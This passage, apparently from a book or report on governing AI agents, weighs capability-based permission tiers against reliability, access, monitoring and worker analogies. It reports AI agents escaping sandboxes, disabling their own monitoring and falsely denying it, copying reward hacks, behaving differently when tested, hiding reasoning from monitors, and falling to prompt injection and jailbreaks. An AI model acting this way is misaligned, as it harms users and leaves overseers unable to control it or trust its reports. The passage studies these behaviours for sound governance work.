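A company that starts its agent on a short list of permissions has to decide later when to lengthen the list, and when to stop asking for approval. An obvious answer is to do both as the agent gets better at its work. This is the idea behind capability-based tiering, though none of the grading schemes described earlier relies on ability alone. The argument for tiering runs as follows:

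1. More capable agents make fewer errors.
2. Agents that make fewer errors cause less harm on average.
3. Tests can show how capable and reliable an agent is before anyone deploys it.
4. So companies should give more capable agents more latitude.

The argument also assumes that most harm comes from agents failing at their tasks. But an agent that does its task very well might still cause harm by ignoring the limits on what it is allowed to do.

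### The case for tiering

The expected-loss rule supports the argument if nothing else changes. As the refund example showed, even a small fall in an agent's error rate can make a check cost more than it saves. Reviewers' time is also limited, and they could spend it checking more dangerous work.

Models have improved in ways that matter for unsupervised work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, attributes their progress mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers give agents increasingly complex tasks and that the agents succeed at them more often. The company has a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, although people still set the priorities and judge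 which results to pursue.

The improvement has also been fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of task that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year. A company that regularly upgrades its model but never revises its rules will soon be supervising a much more capable agent than the one it wrote the rules for.

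### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR calls its measure of task length the time horizon. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours at a 50 per cent success rate in November 2026, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

The 27 hours describe how hard a task is for a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly corrects the misreading that an agent can work alone for that long. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks several times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which the agent is as likely to fail as to succeed, though the agent may finish much sooner than a person would.

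Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on whether somebody checks the result. Suppose a task would take a programmer 27 hours, but she can check an agent's attempt in two. If she lets the agent try first, she spends two hours checking and, half the time, another 27 doing the work herself. That averages 15.5 hours, so the agent saves her 11.5 hours per task. If nobody checks, about half of the finished tasks will be wrong and the company won't know which. The success rate is therefore a good reason to give the agent hard tasks, but not to release its work unchecked.

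Unsupervised work usually needs a much higher success rate, and the agent can reach that rate only on shorter tasks. For a rough idea of how much shorter, assume that the agent is equally likely to fail during each hour's worth of human work. If H is its 50 per cent horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

0.5^(t/H)

If H is 27 hours, the agent would have an 80 per cent chance of completing a task that takes a person 8.7 hours. The chance would be 99 per cent for a task that takes a person about 23 minutes, and 99.9 per cent for one that takes just over two minutes. These figures only illustrate the pattern. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

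In practice, failures are less evenly spread. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that tests an agent on its own tasks may therefore find some on which the agent is far more dependable than its overall score suggests, but it can't identify those tasks from the score alone.

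### Small error rates over many steps

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. If it makes an error in a share e of its steps, and the errors are independent, its chance of making at least one error in n steps is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ:

| Errors per step | 20 steps | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

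An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step as its predecessor, but takes ten times as many steps per task, is about as likely to make at least one mistake in a task. A company that gives a more reliable agent longer tasks can therefore lose the whole improvement.

Agents notice and repair some of their mistakes. If an agent errs in 1 per cent of its steps but repairs nine errors out of ten, its rate of lasting errors is 0.1 per cent. However, it cannot take back an email it has sent or restore a database it has deleted along with the backups. Better recovery is therefore a much stronger reason to allow more latitude in reversible steps than in irreversible ones.

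### How well test scores predict performance at work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can usually score the results. METR compares the tasks to work that a new hire with little background knowledge could do. It reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) estimated this gap from figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. Naam calculated that, at an 80 per cent success rate, time horizons based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may be an artefact of the method, because Naam converted scores on a general capability index into time horizons and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even if the true ratio were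 much smaller, a company that set its tiers by benchmark horizons could badly overestimate what an agent will do reliably at work.

Ability also varies between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents finish 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, or running trained models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). An agent that earned its tier by writing code might therefore receive latitude in work it does poorly.

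The scores are uncertain, which matters if a company uses them as cut-offs. If a company let any agent with a horizon above eight hours work overnight, it could not be sure that Claude Opus 4.6 qualified. METR's estimate for that model was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added harder tasks, but the human completion times remain a source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times, as large as the usual differences between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimate of 27 hours would become 12 or 62. The doubling time barely changed, so METR's data are better evidence of how fast models are improving than of any particular model's horizon.

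Equal steps on the time-horizon scale don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues more broadly that benchmarks can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. A company can use a ranking to choose between two agents, but not to decide whether the better one is good enough to work alone.

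More testing would help, but it is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and probably cost over a million dollars. Most companies would learn more for the same money by running an agent on their own past jobs, where they already know the right answers.

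Such tests can also find faults that have little to do with the model's ability. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank, in a trial where its decisions did not take effect. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A simulation then exposed a badly configured rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A more capable model might have missed the same matches, because the fault was outside the model.

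### When access grows faster than errors fall

Suppose that a test has correctly shown the new billing agent to be more reliable than the old one. It can still do more harm if the company gives it wider access as a reward. In this illustration, both agents change 200 records a week:

| Agent and access | Harmful changes | Average loss from each | Expected loss per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, one customer's records at a time | 2% | £50 | £200 |
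| New agent, same access | 0.5% | £50 | £50 |
| New agent, shared records for all customers | 0.5% | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The new agent makes a quarter as many harmful changes, so the company's expected loss would stay the same if the average loss per harmful change grew fourfold. Here the average grows fortyfold, so the expected loss is ten times what it was with the worse agent. If the new agent also handled five times as many records, the expected loss would be £10,000.

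Wider access may still be worthwhile if it saves the company more than it costs, but the lower error rate no longer makes the arrangement safer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also treats access as a separate source of risk. According to its *Technical primer* (2026), the potential harm from an agent that errs or exceeds its instructions grows with its access and with the stakes of its task.

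In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the limits of their task. AISI had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic, and in a small number of runs they used it against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI responded by pausing its riskiest cyber tests, tightening internet access, monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidering their design. All these measures would make sense however capable the agents were.

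### Capable agents that exceed their limits

Anthropic's tests of its own models show how little ability reveals about propensity. The company placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
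|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessors at finding software faults, yet it overstepped less than a tenth as often as Mythos 5 in tests, so greater ability need not come with worse behaviour. But a company that sorted models by ability alone and put both in its top tier would have given them the same latitude. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. The test scenarios made overstepping easy, so the results allow a comparison between the models but don't predict how often either would overstep at work.

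Ability matters more once an agent oversteps. AISI asked models to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model refused in 64 per cent of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

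In these tests the model was following instructions to escape, so the 45 per cent measures capability, while Anthropic's 3.1 per cent comes closer to measuring its propensity to overstep. Together, the figures suggest that Mythos 5.2 rarely oversteps on its own but could hide this better than earlier models if it did. Propensity therefore matters more as an agent's ability grows, which is a problem for a scheme that tests only ability.

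OpenAI's experience in October 2026 is harder to classify. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reports two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the cause could be "benign" persistence in completing the task, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

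Two cases cannot show how common such behaviour is, but they show why fewer ordinary errors may not reduce this kind of harm. A less capable agent might have got stuck or asked for help where these agents found a way to continue. If persistence was the cause, these agents exceeded a limit because of the same quality that helps agents finish long tasks.

### Whether capable models resist planted instructions

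Agents that read strangers' emails or web pages need to ignore instructions hidden in them. A more capable model might be better at recognising that an email has no authority to change its task, but if fooled, it could also carry out a harmful instruction more competently.

In the Trajectory Labs tests, hidden instructions worked about two hundred times as often against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access as against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off. All of these models do advanced professional work, so differences in general ability could hardly explain so large a gap. Training against this kind of attack seems a more likely explanation, though the software around the models may also have contributed.

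Models have become better protected against jailbreaks, a related attack in which the user, rather than an outsider, tries to get round a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, states that the time AISI's testers needed to find a working jailbreak generally rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a fortyfold improvement. Every system they tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, and protection varied between companies. Newer models are usually more capable, but developers had also worked on their safeguards, so the improvement doesn't show that greater capability makes models more resistant.

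Even a very low attack success rate can be too high for an agent with wide access. At the 0.09 per cent average for Anthropic's latest models, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A company should therefore hesitate to let an agent both read strangers' messages and control customers' accounts, however well it scores.

### When a model suspects that it is in a test

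Tests of propensity are useful only if an agent behaves at work as it does in the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Anthropic also found that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and said this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

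A model could suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, but 凤凰网 reports that AISI also found models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether someone was monitoring them.

If a model suspects it is being tested, the results could be much less informative. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests without a violation, and the model suspects a test in 960 of them. If suspicion does not affect its behaviour, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true violation rate is below about 0.3 per cent. If suspicion makes the model behave better, only the other 40 tests show how it acts when it suspects nothing, and from those the developer can rule out only rates above about 7 per cent at the same confidence level.

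A model that nearly always suspects it is being tested may suspect this during real work too, and behave well because of it. But it might also mistake a real database for a fake one and handle it carelessly. Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on real tasks, but a more capable model may be better at noticing the remaining differences.

A company could rely on monitoring after deployment instead, but greater ability can make that harder as well. Monitors often read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and they can learn less from it if the model can work out more without writing. AISI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at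 leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A more capable agent may make fewer errors and still cause more unnoticed harm if monitors catch a smaller share of them. If an agent takes harmful actions 2 per cent of the time and a monitor catches 80 per cent of them, 0.4 per cent of its actions are harmful and go unnoticed. If a better agent takes harmful actions only 1 per cent of the time but the monitor catches 40 per cent of them, the figure rises to 0.6 per cent. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but a company should measure how well its monitor works on each new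 model before relying on it.

### Agents that copy one another

Developers usually test one agent at a time, while companies increasingly run agents in teams that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether cheating spreads in such teams. The agents received programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

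Seven per cent of the agents working alone cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted in the team's record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The models and the rule were the same in both cases. A company that tested these agents only individually would have missed how much more often they cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

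Rejecting the cheats helped less than one might expect. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that saw them still cheated. The agents may have cheated because they took an accepted cheat as permission, or because even a rejected one showed them code that would pass the test. Vaid found some evidence for both explanations.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 cheated 9 per cent of the time before it saw an accepted cheat and 86 per cent afterwards, while its newer GPT-5.6 Luna went from 44 to 96 per cent. The newer model was therefore no more honest, though the older one may sometimes have failed to work out how to cheat. Vaid also cites research by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, which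 suggests that how models rank depends on the setting.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports similar differences between models. Pairs of agents shared a computing cluster, and one model accounted for most of the cheating. No other model tried it in more than 11 per cent of its runs in either role. The cluster's software stopped each agent from altering the other's jobs, but each agent could still change what its own jobs did.

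Some of Vaid's results suggest ways to contain the problem. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced the number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the team's record contained an accepted cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated even after a warning. Starting afresh worked better. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39 per cent.

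The experiments used programming problems with a deliberate fault, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so they cannot show how often cheating starts in ordinary work. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but on the second all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Still, an agent's test results apply to the conditions of the test, and for many agents those conditions now include what other agents do.

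### What a tier would have to measure

Greater ability is a good reason to let an agent attempt harder work, especially when someone can easily check the result. It can also justify dropping checks on reversible steps, if the company has measured the error rate on those steps and the agent's access stays the same. It does not justify wider access or fewer checks on irreversible actions, because the danger there depends heavily on the size of the loss and on whether the agent keeps to its limits. Aghion and Tirole reached a related conclusion about well-informed subordinates.

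A company that wants tiers could test for the other properties separately. For the billing agent, the tests might look like this:

| Property | Possible test | What a good result could support |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability on this task | Rerun past refunds with known answers | Fewer checks on small refunds |
| Keeping to its limits | Leave forbidden records within reach in a copy of the system | Fewer approvals within its existing permissions |
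| Resistance to outsiders | Hide harmless instructions in sample emails | Reading customers' messages unsupervised |
| Ease of monitoring | Have it attempt a forbidden change in the copy, and count how often the monitor notices | Reviewing some actions afterwards instead of approving them |
| Behaviour in a team | Show it another agent's accepted cheat | Sharing work records with other agents |

The agent should have to pass every test that applies to its task, because a high score for ability cannot make up for a low score for staying within its limits. Averaging the scores would hide this weakness. The tests also need to be repeated for every new version. The rate of overstepping fell sharply between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, but it could rise in a later version.

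Passing would allow a company to consider granting more latitude but would not oblige it to. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay at levels where people still call, instruct or supervise the agent, and they would not give an agent more autonomy than its organisation is prepared to be accountable for. For the billing company, that means deciding who will answer to customers for a mistake in their records before deciding whether the agent may change those records alone.

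## Where the comparison between agents and workers holds and fails

Employers have to answer for their workers' mistakes, yet they let most workers make some decisions alone because they cannot foresee every decision a job will involve or afford to supervise each one. They leave many details to the worker and keep the right to set the aims, inspect the results and end the arrangement. A company with an AI agent cannot foresee or supervise everything either, so it seems to have good reason to do the same.

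Deciding how much latitude to give is a similar problem for AI agents and workers, but the solution used for workers may not carry over to agents. Employers who grant discretion also rely on wages, careers, goodwill and the threat of dismissal.

### Incomplete instructions and costly supervision

The legal scholar Noam Kolt develops the comparison in detail in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). The paper draws on the economics of principals and agents, the field that includes Aghion and Tirole's model. It also uses the common law of agency, the rules English and American courts have developed for people who act for others, such as lawyers acting for clients.

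In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. The user doesn't specify which website to use, what to sell or how to market it. Human agents often face such gaps, and American law expects them to reasonably infer what the principal wants and sometimes ask. Kolt thinks AI agents will need similar rules. One option is to train them to be uncertain about the user's goals, which should make them ask more often.

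Better instructions may not remove the need to give an agent latitude, because many jobs don't have a fixed list of variables. Taylor wrote detailed instructions for metal cutting, but he had only twelve variables and spent 26 years on them. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless to passengers who had to specify every action on the way to their destination. The car must also avoid accidents without time to consult anybody.

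Supervising an agent is hard for some of the same reasons as supervising a worker. Mateescu's 2026 workshop paper, *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, describes delegation as a trade-off between expertise and control. Managers delegate because they lack the time or knowledge to do everything themselves, and the same lack makes it hard to check the work. Kolt adds that agents may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow.

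The comparison also holds for ultimate authority. Friedman distinguished being in charge from directing the work, and a company can likewise let an agent choose its methods while keeping the power to stop it. Mateescu argues that delegation to an agent is legitimate only under five conditions:

- The user has authorised it and can revoke the authority.
- The agent's authority has clear limits.
- The user can find out what the agent did and why.
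- The user can interrupt, revise or refuse its actions.
- The user keeps enough practical skill to supervise and judge the work.

An employer might accept the first four conditions for a worker, at least in outline, but the fifth is less familiar. Under Taylor's system, managers collected the workers' knowledge and left the workers with less need for judgment, whereas Mateescu worries that the person in charge will lose the knowledge. The conditions are normative, and Mateescu does not test whether meeting them prevents harm.

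*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this literature, objects that such accounts rely heavily on the common law and leave out civil, religious and customary law. This omission matters for deciding who must pay when an agent causes a loss, because the answer may differ between countries. It matters less for Kolt's main argument, which uses agency law to analyse the problem without claiming that AI agents are legally agents. The standard American summary of the law currently treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

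### Agents as powerful insiders

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026), Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, advises companies to treat advanced models as insider risks, much as they treat employees with access to important systems. He does not assume that the models are malicious, only that any capable insider can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. Companies already guard against this by checking identities, limiting privileges and logging activity.

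Nadella wants the controls on an agent to sit outside the model, so that the model cannot bypass them. He also wants an authorised person to be able to pause the agent or shut it down mid-task. He thinks companies remain responsible for what a model does, whatever its provider has promised (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*).

Nadella said in Sydney in November that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee has. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, adds that a bank does not let a brilliant analyst sign for its treasury account, because how capable someone is and how much to delegate to them are separate questions. The example suggests that employers do not give workers more power simply because they are more able.

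Nadella borrows from employment only the precautions that don't depend on a worker's loyalty. He concludes that the most trustworthy system is one that lets companies "trust the model the least", which is closer to direct control than to responsible autonomy. This makes his advice hard to fault on safety, but he says little about how much useful work a heavily contained agent can do. Microsoft also sells security software, so it has an interest in companies buying such controls.

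### Loyalty without a career

Responsible autonomy depends on workers using their discretion in the firm's interest. They may do so because they identify with the firm, hope for promotion or fear dismissal. Kolt doubts that these motives have close equivalents in AI agents. An agent has no use for a bonus, no savings to pay a fine from and no professional licence to lose, and it may not care about its reputation.

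Developers could try to give agents such motives, but that would create the conflict of interest that pay and penalties are supposed to manage. An agent that valued its own money might respond to fines, but it would also have a reason to enrich itself at the user's expense, as Kolt points out, following the philosopher Matthew Oliver. Similarly, an agent that valued its freedom could have a reason to resist being shut down.

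The lack of a career also removes some familiar problems. Taylor's machinists held back output because they expected employers to cut the piece rate, but an AI agent has no rate to protect. Kolt argues that human agents often cause harm through disloyalty, and AI agents often through incompetence. For example, an AI customer service agent might misstate the company's policy when it meets an unfamiliar case.

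That contrast has weakened since Kolt drew it in 2025. The OpenAI agents that weakened the company's monitoring while carrying out routine instructions did not fail for lack of ability. An agent can exceed its limits without any self-interest, so a company needs a substitute for the loyalty that keeps a good employee within limits.

Training is the obvious candidate. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft focuses on human control and will guide model development from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task rather than work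 around the rules.

Such a code resembles the efforts of Friedman's managers to win workers' loyalty, since both are meant to shape behavior when nobody is watching. The rule about failing a task is especially relevant to agents that overstep a limit because they keep trying to finish. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it is not yet known how well models will follow it.

The company that uses an agent usually didn't train it. An employer can choose its staff and spend years winning them over, while a company that buys an agent gets one whose tendencies a developer has already shaped. Kolt asks whether developers might also expect agents to serve the developers' commercial interests. A purchasing agent could favour suppliers that have a deal with its developer. In this respect, an agent is more like a temporary worker from an outside agency than an employee.

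Pay and penalties can still affect the people around the agent. If the head of customer support is accountable for the agent's wrong refunds, she has a reason to set sensible limits and read the records. Kolt similarly proposes dividing legal liability among those who design, operate and use agents.

### Whether close control spoils an agent's work

In Falk and Kosfeld's experiments, students tended to give less when a principal imposed a minimum. If AI agents reacted similarly to close control, a company would have another reason to give them latitude.

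The experiment gives no reason to expect this, because the effect depended on how people interpreted another person's choice. But language models learn from human writing, which includes many descriptions of resentful employees, so instructions full of threats and suspicion might conceivably lead to worse work even if the agent feels no resentment.

A company could check this by running its own agent on the same 200 past tasks in two versions, with the same model and permissions, and telling the agent in only one version that a person will review every step. If the quality of the work differed more between the two versions than between repeated runs of one version, the notice would be affecting the work. Without such a result, a company should not count on better effort as a benefit of latitude.

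Control can affect agents in other ways. AISI found that some models behave differently when monitored, and a blocked agent may look for another route, as Claude did with the report it could not upload. An employer might explain the rule to an offended worker, but a company whose agent keeps trying to get around a block needs to close the other route and give the agent a way to report that it is stuck.

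Close control can also wear out the supervisors who approve the work, as permission prompts did at Gusto, and this strain is easy to overlook.

### Saving attention without giving up the last word

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who has the right to decide may search harder for good projects because he expects to get the one he prefers. An AI agent gets no private benefit from having its proposal chosen, unless training has given it something that works like one. The company can make the agent search more thoroughly by paying for a longer run or letting it read more records, without giving it the right to decide.

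Suppose the best fix for the tax error is worth £1,000 to the billing company, and the agent's preferred fix is worth £950 on average. The agent has a 90 per cent chance of finding its fix, no matter who decides. A programmer can also investigate, which costs £120 and gives her a 40 per cent chance of finding the best fix. Under the model's rules, the company can expect these results:

| Arrangement | Expected value after costs |
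|---|---|
| Programmer investigates and has the last word | £793 |
| Programmer investigates, but the agent has the last word | £775 |
| Programmer accepts the agent's proposal without investigating | £855 |

The programmer should accept the proposal, because investigating costs £120 and adds only £58. If the agent often misunderstood what the company needed and its fix was worth only £500 on average, she should investigate. The company could then expect £550, compared with £450 if she accepted the proposal.

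In this example, giving the agent the final decision costs the company £18 if the programmer investigates and makes no difference if she doesn't. To encourage initiative in a human subordinate, an employer may need to give up the right to interfere, but the company can keep that right with an agent and use it less often.

If authority does not increase an AI agent's initiative, the reasons to give it latitude are speed and saved human attention. This is an inference from Aghion and Tirole's model of people, which they did not apply to AI. It would need revising if experiments showed that agents do better work when nobody can overrule them.

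Giving the agent more latitude could still save a lot of time. If an agent stops for approval twelve times during a repair and a programmer takes a quarter of an hour to answer each time, the repair takes three hours longer. If the company instead let the agent work in a private copy and reviewed the finished change, it would avoid most of the waiting and could still reject the result.

### Taking latitude back

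The managers Friedman described found it hard to take discretion back from workers, but the billing company can change its agent's permissions within a minute, and the agent won't go on strike in response. The company can therefore give the agent more latitude for a week and withdraw it if the results are poor.

But stopping an agent may be easier than dealing with the work it leaves half done. Suppose an agent is correcting 10,000 invoices, and a programmer notices a mistake and shuts it down after 4,000. Some customers now have invoices under the new rule and others under the old one. Nadella's emergency brake prevents further changes, but someone must still repair or finish the work. Kolt also warns that shutting down an agent can be expensive when a lot depends on it, and that some agents may be able to resist.

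An agent that can create other agents is even harder to stop, because the helpers may keep running without it. Under common law, a human agent can generally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent, or in an emergency when the principal cannot be reached. A company could adopt a similar rule and make sure stopping the main agent also stops its helpers.

Employees who have arranged their work around an agent may object when it loses access, much as Friedman's workers objected when managers took away discretion they had been given. Because an agent's latitude is easy to withdraw, a company may also give too little thought to granting it. Neely complains that most companies decide both what an agent is able to do and what it is allowed to do "with a single click".

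### One mistake in many copies

A company can run as many copies of a model as it is willing to pay for, and they may all make the same mistake. Suppose a new tax rule is confusingly worded, so that a clerk or a model has a 5 per cent chance of misreading it. The table compares twenty clerks who each read the rule independently with twenty copies of a model that always read it the same way:

| | Twenty clerks | Twenty copies |
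|---|---|---|
| Average number that misread the rule | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one does | 64% | 5% |
| Chance that all do | Almost zero | 5% |

The average number of mistakes is the same, but the clerks are unlikely to make more than a few at once. If the company can correct one clerk's invoices in an afternoon but could not cope with errors in every customer's bill, the clerks are the safer choice. They can also check one another, since the chance that two independent clerks both misread the rule is only a quarter of 1 per cent. A second identical copy of an agent would miss the error because it would misread the rule in the same way.

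Real workers and real models fall between these extremes. Twenty clerks will all make the same mistake if they learn the rule from the same faulty manual, and they can go on strike together, as Friedman's employers knew. Copies of a model do not always give the same answer to the same question. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the way these models generate text makes their results vary even in similar situations. The company may also be able to correct every copy at once, while it would have to retrain each clerk.

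Nadella recommends that no important result depend on a single model, and that no model check its own work. This helps only if the second model makes different mistakes from the first. Ghanem's ratio could measure whether it does. Nadella also warns that a company may end up using one model it cannot understand to watch another.

### Instructions from strangers

In Friedman's theory, labour is hard to control because workers have wills of their own. An agent may instead be hard to control because an outsider directs it through prompt injection, which Mitchell and colleagues call hijacking. In their example, a malicious outsider instructs an agent to leak confidential information, then uses that information to damage the user's reputation or finances and to find further victims.

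Employees can also be tricked into paying false invoices, or bribed. Kolt notes that language models cast doubt on an older view that computers are easier to fool than people because they cannot tell when someone is joking, or has typed 1,000 but meant 100. A modern agent may well spot a mistyped number that a tired clerk would miss.

An attacker can make more attempts against an agent than against a worker. A clerk who has received three strange requests from the same address will probably distrust the fourth. An agent that handles each email in a new session has no information about the first three unless the company keeps a record and gives the agent access to it. An attacker can therefore try many wordings until one works, then send it to every company using the same model.

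Loyalty protects a company less with agents than with employees. A loyal worker who realises that a request comes from a fraudster has good reason to refuse it. An agent can mistake a planted instruction for one from the company, and a stronger tendency to obey the company could make it more likely to comply. Training can help models tell the two apart, but the company still needs to limit what an agent can do after reading a stranger's text.

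### Replaying an agent's work

A company can examine an agent in ways that would be impossible or intolerable with a worker. Kolt notes that developers can make agents produce detailed records automatically. Developers also know a model's technical design and training data, and can read the intermediate reasoning it writes.

After a wrong refund, for example, the billing company could restore a copy of its records from that morning and run the agent on the same request a hundred times. If the agent made the mistake in 40 runs, the company could reword the instruction and try again. It could also give the agent different amounts of latitude on the same cases and compare the results. Bandiera and colleagues needed 600 procurement officers and the cooperation of a provincial government to run such a comparison with people, and they couldn't have the same officer make the same purchase twice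 with no memory of the first time.

A replay is an imperfect copy of the original event because the agent may act differently, the customer cannot react to a new reply, and the developer may have changed the model in the meantime. To guard against model changes, the company should record which version it used and repeat its tests after an update. Nadella recommends testing the whole system continuously, including how it handles failures and attacks. He also wants companies to be able to reproduce a result without relying on the model's own account of it.

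Observation can also change how an agent behaves, but often in the opposite direction from the machinists in Taylor's workshop. They had a reason to work slowly when they saw a man with a stopwatch, so Taylor risked underestimating them. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, which could lead the billing company to overestimate its agent.

Even so, a company can repeat an agent's work, an advantage it lacks with workers. An employer often has to grant a worker discretion before finding out how the worker will use it. With an agent, a company can learn much of this beforehand by running the agent on copies of its records, where mistakes don't harm customers.

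### Who has the bargaining power

Some of Friedman's central workers gained discretion because they could stop production. An agent does not bargain over its conditions. The nearest counterpart to the workers' bargaining power is the company's dependence on a particular model or its vendor. If the vendor raises its prices, withdraws the model or changes how it behaves, a company that has built its billing around that model may have to accept the change.

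Vendors are an imperfect match for unions, because a union could demand more discretion for its members, while a vendor mainly wants to sell its product. But vendors do influence how much latitude agents get, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default for many users of Claude Code. A vendor that charges by usage may also earn more if agents run longer without stopping.

Companies can become more dependent on AI providers as they share more information with them. ITPro's *A company should be able to use a model without giving up* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in July 2026 that providers can gain access to their customers' proprietary knowledge, leaving customers "paying twice". A firm that loses what makes it distinctive is in a weaker position the next time it negotiates. Microsoft sells both its own models and access to other companies' models,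 so it stands to gain if customers spread their work among several.

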